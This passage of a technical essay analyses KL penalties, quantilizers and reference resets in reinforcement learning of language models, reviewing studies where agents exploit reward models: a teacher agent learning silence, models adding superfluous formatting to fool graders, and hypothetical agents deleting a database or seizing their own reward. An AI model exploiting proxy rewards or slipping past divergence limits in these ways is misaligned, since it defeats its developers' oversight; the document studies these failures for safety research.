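Cohen and colleagues prove this for an imitator that considers every computable explanation of the data and assigns a weight of $2^{-n}$ to an explanation that takes $n$ bits to write as a program. Any explanation of how the administrators behave can be modified to predict the same behaviour until some event happens for the first time, and reward-maximizing behaviour from then on. Both versions fit all past data equally well. If the modification adds $\Delta$ bits, the imitator assigns at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of its weight to explanations modified this way. An agent can therefore switch to behaviour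 that earns nearly maximal reward, and continue it for the rest of its life, with a total divergence from the imitator of at most $\Delta$ bits.

If a switch took 100 extra bits (69 nats), an agent's KL allowance would reach that total after 173 tokens at 0.4 nats per token, the rate in Ziegler and colleagues' story experiment. More training data hardly helps, because it affects the bound only by changing which events are still unprecedented. The complexity of the simplest unprecedented event increases over time, but more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

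The imitator resembles the special base in itaibn0's argument against quantilizers, which gives an $n$-bit strategy a probability of about $2^{-n}$. Here that probability comes from careful reasoning about unfamiliar situations, not from random behaviour. A quantilizer with a moderate $q$ is still fairly safe against a 100-bit switch, since $2^{-100}$ is negligible even when multiplied by 100. The danger comes with large total KL budgets, very small $q$, or very simple switches.

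The theorem concerns an idealized predictor that no computer could run. The theorem is alarming only if nearly maximal reward is dangerous and the agent is clever enough to find out how to get it. Cohen and colleagues think both conditions will hold for advanced agents, which might take control of their own reward.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested whether anything similar happens in practice by training an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral-8x7B played the student and also served as the agent's base. Another model scored how positive the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1. Because they had trouble tuning an ordinary KL penalty, they capped the agent's total divergence from the base at 10 or 20 nats per conversation of 256 tokens.

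The agents learned to say nothing. An empty message from the teacher tended to produce an empty reply, which scored a neutral 0.5, and short exchanges left room for more of them. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early to establish the pattern. After a few empty exchanges, the base model predicted more of them, so continuing added little divergence. With 10 nats, the agent managed this only some of the time.

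In pairwise comparisons of conversations by GPT-3.5-turbo, the untrained base beat the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and the 10-nat agent 85% of the time. When Cohen and colleagues made the conversations longer without changing the total budget, silence became no less common with 10 nats and more common with 20. They therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

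If an agent behaves a certain way almost every time and its divergence from the base policy is 10 nats, the base policy must give that behaviour a probability of roughly one in 22,000 or more. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even that share of the real teachers who wrote the training data would keep answering a worried student with silence. They didn't examine the data, so this is a guess, but it seems reasonable. The experiment supports their claim that an agent can exploit simple behaviour that an imitator has failed to rule out. It doesn't test whether the most rewarding behaviour is usually simple, which the theorem also requires.

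### Asking for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models assigns it. These probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Pessimistic imitator |
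|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back up | 90% | 80% | 95% | 88.3% | 80% |
| Delete | 0% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.37% | 0% |
| Other | 10% | 19.9% | 4% | 11.3% | 4% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | – | 16% |

A 0.01-quantilizer might delete the database in 37% of jobs if its base is the average, but it would never do so if its base is the pessimistic imitator. As long as one of the plausible models is correct, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted people do, so any KL budget or density-ratio cap relative to the imitator also holds relative to the people.

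The agent should need help less and less often, since an earlier theorem by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) shows that the cubed probabilities of asking have a finite sum over an infinite lifetime. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. A handful of separately trained networks might approximate the set of plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the networks might all miss the same possibility.

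Imitators can also fail by being too certain. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) studies agents whose actions are continuous quantities, such as forces, and whose base is a bell curve around the predicted expert action. Shifting the average action by $\delta$ adds $\delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$ nats to the penalty when both curves have variance $\sigma^2$, so the penalty grows without bound as the base's variance approaches zero. In experiments with a base that reached 60% of the best performance, a smaller variance slowed or prevented learning. The penalty kept the agent close to a single prediction of the expert's action rather than to the range of actions experts take.

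### How much harm does the base do?

Even if designers could sample from the trusted people directly, they would still have to estimate how much harm those people do. *Embedded Agency* describes setting a quantilizer's $q$ by dividing the base's expected error by the expected error designers will accept. For rare disasters, the base's expected error is very hard to estimate. If designers watch 1,000 actions without a disaster, they can be 95% confident only that the base rate is below about 0.3%. A 0.01-quantilizer might then cause a disaster in as many as 30% of cases. To get its guaranteed rate below one in 10,000 with the same confidence by observation alone, they would need to watch about three million actions without a disaster.

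Relying on the designers' judgment instead is risky, even if they have good reasons to think that no administrator would ever delete the database, because the actions a strong optimizer selects are the ones most likely to expose a mistake in that judgment. *Embedded Agency* asks whether anyone's prior can account for the problems with proposals that an optimizer has selected because they look good under that prior.

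The agent would have difficulty working out $q$ for itself, because its experience consists largely of proxy rewards. These usually improve as selection gets stricter, whether or not the hidden cost is rising. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) defines a quantilizing agent whose threshold is a fixed parameter and leaves open when the agent could adapt it through experience.

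### When is quantilizing worth it?

Quantilizing should help when doing somewhat better than people is good enough. The proxy has to identify fairly common actions that are much better than average, or the agent takes on extra risk for little gain. People's ordinary behaviour must also already handle whatever the proxy leaves out well, including benefits as well as harms. For example, if administrators routinely fix small problems that nobody records, an agent that selects for free disk space may leave those problems unfixed.

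The last condition is hardest to meet for an agent with broad freedom to act, whose decisions may have large effects that neither the proxy nor the demonstrations capture. It is easier to meet for a narrow task with a clear end point.

The choice of $q$ also depends on where the harmful actions lie in the ranking. In the complaints example, a large $q$ includes too many plain apologies, and a $q$ of 0.05 leaves only false promises. One could instead choose at random among all actions rated within, say, 10% of the best. This avoids mediocre actions, but in the example it would select a false promise every time, and it places no general cap on density ratios.

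A more promising approach is to design the task so that a safe plan can earn the full reward. If the company knows that a replacement is a good answer to any complaint, it can cap ratings at 4. Replacements and false promises then tie for the highest rating, and a quantilizer that breaks ties in the clerk's proportions makes false promises 25% of the time for every $q$ up to 0.2. Without the cap, lowering $q$ from 0.2 to 0.05 would raise the rate of false promises from 25% to 100%.

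## What happens when a language model's reference moves during training?

The guarantees for a fixed base assume that it stays the same throughout training, but many developers of language models let it move. Some use *reference resets*, periodically replacing the reference with a copy of the partly trained model. Others penalize divergence from a mixture of the original and current models, or drop the penalty altogether.

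### What developers report

DeepSeek used resets to train its reasoning models. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company gave the KL penalty a weight of 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 rounds. DeepSeek used the same penalty weight and reset interval in the first reinforcement-learning stage for R1.

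*Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes the prolonged training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code and puzzles. As training went on, the penalty could come to dominate the objective, even with a weight of only 0.0001, and the policy then changed less and less. NVIDIA therefore reset the reference when scores on held-out problems fell or stopped improving. One reset reversed a sharp decline in coding scores. But NVIDIA also restarted the optimizer (the program that turns gradients into parameter updates) at each reset, so the new reference may not be the only cause of the recovery.

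*DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, omits the penalty for models that write long chains of reasoning, arguing that the restriction is unnecessary because these models can move far from the original during training. NVIDIA replies that this is often true of models without earlier fine-tuning, but that a small penalty kept its own, already fine-tuned model stable and its responses varied. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 also dropped the penalty, while those of Kimi K2 kept it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps a penalty but varies its strength by subject, because a weak penalty or none can improve results in mathematics. These developers' reports all date from 2025, so practice may have changed.

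DAPO's argument seems incomplete to me. A penalty would certainly restrict a model that moves far from its original, but whether that restriction is useful depends on the reward. DAPO and DeepSeek both relied mainly on rewards that are harder to exploit than a reward model. DAPO uses a rule that checks the final answer. DeepSeek also avoided reward models when it trained for reasoning, because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training. It did use them to train R1 on general requests, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training could lead the model to exploit them.

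### Why resets weaken the penalty

Suppose that training reaches the best policy before each reset. Let $\pi_i$ be the policy after $i$ rounds, with $\pi_0=b$. Each round applies the exponential formula with the previous policy as the reference, so

$$\pi_i(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_{i-1}(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\lambda}\ \propto\ \pi_{i-2}(a\mid s)\,e^{2r(s,a)/\lambda}\ \propto\ \cdots\ \propto\ b(a\mid s)\,e^{i\,r(s,a)/\lambda}.$$

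This is the best policy for a single penalty toward the original base with weight $\lambda/i$. Ackermann and colleagues derive this, as does *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (Song and Zhu, 2026). If proxy rewards have range $R$, the cap on density ratios relative to the original base therefore rises from $e^{R/\lambda}$ to $e^{iR/\lambda}$.

For the server agent with $\lambda=1$, resets raise the probability of deletion from 7 in a million after the first round to about 55% after the seventh, exactly as the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm did.

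Someone who measured only the divergence from the latest reference might not notice how far the policy has moved. The seventh round adds 0.45 nats by that measure, and no earlier round adds more than about 0.15, but by then the policy is 6.9 nats from the human administrators' policy. Developers who use resets should therefore keep a copy of the original model and also measure the divergence from it.

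With a single state, resets and the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm are the same procedure, because averaging the policy over one state leaves it unchanged. With several states, the algorithm still leaves an information cost because its reference is an average across states. A reset instead copies the model's response to every prompt into the reference, so the next round starts with no penalty.

In the example of the assistant that should ask about ambiguous instructions, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm at $\lambda=0.5$ leads the assistant never to ask. If it starts from the same uniform base but uses resets instead, after three rounds it asks about 99.8% of ambiguous instructions and 0.2% of clear ones. This is better if the proxy reward is right, but if it is wrong, resets bring the assistant just as close to the wrong behaviour.

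### How closely does real training follow the formula?

Song and Zhu trained the open model Qwen3.5-9B for eight rounds on each of two small tasks. In one, the model repeatedly chose which of seven other safety tests to run next. The researchers knew the reward for each choice but left it out of the prompt, so they could compare the model's choice probabilities with the formula.

Song and Zhu used a penalty weight of 0.375, which should have acted like a weight of 0.047 after eight rounds. The actual changes matched a weight of about 0.14 on one task and 0.16 on the other, so eight rounds had the effect of about two and a half fully trained ones. Once they had estimated this factor for each task, the formula's predicted changes in choice probabilities had correlations of 0.76 and 0.89 with the measured changes.

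They attribute the gap to too little training in each round. The gap almost disappeared with starting weights of 1.5 or more, where each round has less to change. Incomplete training therefore delays the loss of protection but doesn't prevent it. At a third of the ideal pace, the server agent would reach a 55% chance of deletion after 21 rounds instead of seven.

For DeepSeek's reasoning models, the resets may have removed little protection because the penalty was already very weak. Under the exponential formula, a one-point advantage at $\lambda=0.001$ multiplies an action's odds by $e^{1000}$ even without a reset. DeepSeek's training method rescales rewards, which would change this figure but not the conclusion. The limited amount of training, rather than the penalty, probably kept the model near its original.

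### Mixing the original and current models

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, penalize divergence from both the original model $b$ and the current model $\pi_t$:

$$\lambda\Big[\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,b)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\Big].$$

The share $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. When the two log-ratios are added together, the references combine into $b^{\alpha}\pi_t^{1-\alpha}$, apart from a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The best next policy is therefore

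$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ b(a\mid s)^{\alpha}\,\pi_t(a\mid s)^{1-\alpha}\,e^{r(s,a)/\lambda}.$$

To see where this leads, write the policy after $t$ rounds as $\pi_t\propto b\,e^{k_t r/\lambda}$, with $k_0=0$. Putting this into the formula gives $k_{t+1}=(1-\alpha)k_t+1$, and so

$$k_t=\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^t}{\alpha}\ \longrightarrow\ \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

The policy approaches $b\,e^{r/(\alpha\lambda)}$, the solution for a fixed penalty toward the original base with weight $\alpha\lambda$. Once the policy stops changing, its divergence from the current model is zero, so only the penalty toward the original has any effect.

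The table shows the probability that the server agent deletes the database, with $\lambda=1$ throughout.

| Rounds | Fixed base ($\alpha=1$) | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=0.2$ | Resets ($\alpha=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 in a million | 7 in a million | 7 in a million | 7 in a million |
| 3 | 7 in a million | 33 in a million | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| 7 | 7 in a million | 53 in a million | 0.3% | 55% |
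| 20 | 7 in a million | 55 in a million | 1.9% | Almost 100% |
| Limit | 7 in a million | 55 in a million | 2.2% | 100% |

For any positive $\alpha$, no action becomes more than $e^{R/(\alpha\lambda)}$ times as likely as it was under the original, however long training lasts. With resets alone, enough rounds can push this ratio past any cap. But the cap from a positive $\alpha$ can be too high to be useful. With $\alpha=0.1$, the server agent still ends up deleting the database 99.8% of the time.

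Designers could offset this by raising $\lambda$. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\lambda=10$, the agent approaches the same policy as with a fixed base and $\lambda=1$, but in smaller steps. In theory, a fixed base with a different $\lambda$ can therefore lead to any policy that a mixed reference can. If a mixed reference produces better models, the reason must be the path that training takes.

He and colleagues used much weaker anchors than these. In their tests of different settings, they held $\alpha$ at 0.1 in one series and $\lambda$ at 0.05 in another. Together these values give an anchor weight of 0.005. At that weight, if one response scores one standard deviation higher than another, its odds relative to the other increase by a factor of $e^{200}$. They also rescaled the scores in every batch to have a standard deviation of 1. If the responses' scores become more similar during training,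 this rescaling has the same effect as lowering $\lambda$, so the guarantee weakens.

### Do resets produce better models?

Ackermann and colleagues compared resets with a fixed penalty by training models to summarize Reddit posts. They used a separate, larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward, both to label the preferences that trained the proxy reward and to judge the final summaries. In a second experiment, which used general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, the language model GPT-4.1-Nano labelled the preferences and judged the responses. The table shows how often the judge preferred the model's response to a reference response.

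| Task | Model | Fixed penalty | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| AlpacaFarm | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| AlpacaFarm | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| AlpacaFarm | Qwen 2.5 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

Resets helped a lot in three of the four summarization experiments but not on AlpacaFarm. The smaller differences probably mean little, because when Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole procedure for the 1.5B model on AlpacaFarm, the win rate with a fixed penalty ranged from 25.1% to 38.5% across three runs. They also stopped these runs early, when the win rate on training prompts was highest, so there may have been less exploitation for resets to prevent.

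A weaker effective penalty can't explain the large gains on summaries. Ackermann and colleagues compared resets at a weight of 0.3 with a fixed penalty at 0.06. The two should lead to the same policy after five rounds of resets. After 1,200 training steps, the proxy rewards were similar, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. They also tried keeping the original reference and lowering the weight to $\lambda/i$ in round $i$. This did better than a constant weight, but not as well as resets. The exponential formula has only one solution, so at least some of these runs must not have reached it, and the runs with resets seem to have ended at a better policy.

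Their explanation is that resets lead training toward *flat optima*, where small changes to the model hardly affect the proxy reward. Suppose two nearly identical answers get very different scores, perhaps because the judge misscores unusual formatting in one of them. If true quality changes only gradually between similar answers, the proxy must be wrong about at least one of the two. A model at a sharp peak in the proxy reward is therefore more likely to be exploiting an error.

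The training records fit this account. The gradient measures how strongly the proxy reward responds to small changes in the model. It rose sharply after each reset and fell once the reward had levelled off, and the reward model's errors fell with it. The next round could then start from a region where the proxy was more accurate. Ackermann and colleagues therefore kept training after the reward had stopped improving, usually for 200 steps per round.

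However, their proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which describes text poorly. They also acknowledge that a flat region can be wrong throughout. For example, if customers overrate every false promise regardless of wording, similar answers get similar scores and nothing about the proxy looks suspicious. Resets would not protect against such an error.

The same paper proposes penalizing the size of the gradient directly, without a KL penalty. This raised the win rate of the 3B model on AlpacaFarm to 59.2%, higher than with either kind of reference. But an agent trained this way has no reference, so the method doesn't limit how much more likely a harmful action can become.

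### What happens without a penalty?

Removing the KL penalty can do little damage when a rule checks the answers but a great deal when the reward is easier to fool. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, starting from 37.5% accuracy. When a rule checked the answers, the model reached 72.9% without the penalty and 72.4% with it. When a language model of the same size graded the answers, accuracy rose to 55.5% with the penalty but fell to 1.9% without it. When they ran a similar experiment with a smaller model, it added superfluous brackets and formatting tags that raised the grader's scores.

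The results for rule-based rewards agree with *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), where removing the KL penalty changed average accuracy relatively little on five sets of mathematics problems. But training without a penalty can collapse even when the reward is reliable. This happened easily in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), where a penalty weight of 0.0001 was enough to prevent it.

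However, a penalty can keep training stable without a trusted base. The experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) included models that were trained from scratch and so had no trusted original. The comparison method penalized divergence from the version of the model that had just generated the training samples. Without this penalty, errors increased during training when the reward came only at the end of a task. This reference moves with the model, so the penalty limits how fast the model changes but not how far it eventually goes. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an objective with no penalty doesn't include the base model, so training can also erase abilities that the reward doesn't measure.

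### Gains from a mixed reference

In the paper by He and colleagues, the cleanest test of mixing penalties toward the original and current models uses *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a standard training method that limits how far each update can move the model. Adding a penalty toward the current model to the usual penalty toward the original raised PPO's win rate against the original model from 80.9% to 90.4% on requests for help. Without PPO's limit on each update, the win rate was 88.4%.

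He and colleagues also developed a simpler method based on the mixed reference. It fine-tunes the model on its own responses, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. Averaged over summarization, helpfulness and harmlessness, its win rate against the original was 92.4%, compared with 85.2% for the best existing method. Most of that gain came from summarization, where the win rates were 98.3% and 83.0%. On harmlessness, the rates were 85.8% and 85.5%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The new method also changes how the model learns, so its advantage doesn't come from the reference alone.

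The paper's graphs of reward against divergence are also hard to interpret. They show higher reward at lower divergence for the new method, but the paper measures that method's divergence from both the original model and the current one, weighted by $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is small, most of the weight is on the current model, which is always close. The measured divergence could therefore be low even after the model has moved a long way from the original.

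Reducing $\alpha$ improved performance and made responses longer. At $\alpha=0$, where nothing keeps the model close to the original, it wrote unnecessarily long responses, and 8% of them lacked an end-of-text marker. He and colleagues interpret this as exploitation of the reward. So a small share of the original reference may prevent some obvious failures, even when its theoretical guarantee is very weak.

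### Average quality and rare harm

A win rate measures average quality, while the density-ratio cap limits how likely any given action can become. A training method can raise the win rate while loosening the cap. Suppose a new method makes most answers better but raises the probability of a disastrous answer from one in a million to one in 10,000. A test on 1,000 prompts, the number He and colleagues used, would miss the disastrous answer about 90% of the time, and a single occurrence would change the win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points.

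The results above for resets, mixed references and dropped penalties all concern average quality or accuracy, or failures common enough to see in a small sample. They are good evidence about everyday mistakes in the reward, such as a judge that favors long answers, but they don't show whether the original base still limits rare harm. Song and Zhu come closer to testing this, because they measured the probabilities of individual choices, with 4,096 samples for each state. But none of those choices was harmful, and the reward was correct by definition.

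Researchers could test the limit by choosing a recognizable bad response with a known, small probability under the original model, rewarding it in the proxy, and measuring its probability after each reset. With a mixed reference, the probability should level off if training follows the formula, while with resets it should keep rising.

### When the code penalizes something else

The derivations above assume that training really does penalize $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,b)$. In *DeepSeek-R1* and *Scaling Up RL*, the training objective instead contains an estimate of this divergence for each sampled response:

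$$\frac{b(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}-\ln\frac{b(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}-1.$$

Averaged over responses from the current policy, this estimate equals the correct KL divergence. But training follows the gradient, and changing the policy also changes which responses it produces. If the program differentiates the estimate but ignores the change in responses, the average gradient is that of $\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\pi)$, which has the two policies in the opposite order.

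For rare actions, the order of the arguments in the KL penalty matters a lot. $\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\pi)$ averages over what the base does, and the administrators almost never delete the database. If the server agent deletes it with probability $p$, the penalty is only about $-\ln(1-p)$. With a proxy advantage of 2 and $\lambda=1$, the agent maximizes $2p+\ln(1-p)$, so it deletes the database half the time, compared with 7 times in a million under the intended penalty.

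*DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects the gradient by multiplying each estimate by the ratio of the current policy to the policy that generated the sample. DeepSeek said it did this for stability, because the uncorrected gradient can give huge weights to tokens that are much less likely under the current policy than under the reference. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that, with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on math problems, versions with correct gradients always outperformed the uncorrected one. Ackermann and colleagues also put their KL penalty directly into the training objective, using the standard estimate from a software library, so the fixed penalty they compared with resets might have done better with a corrected gradient.
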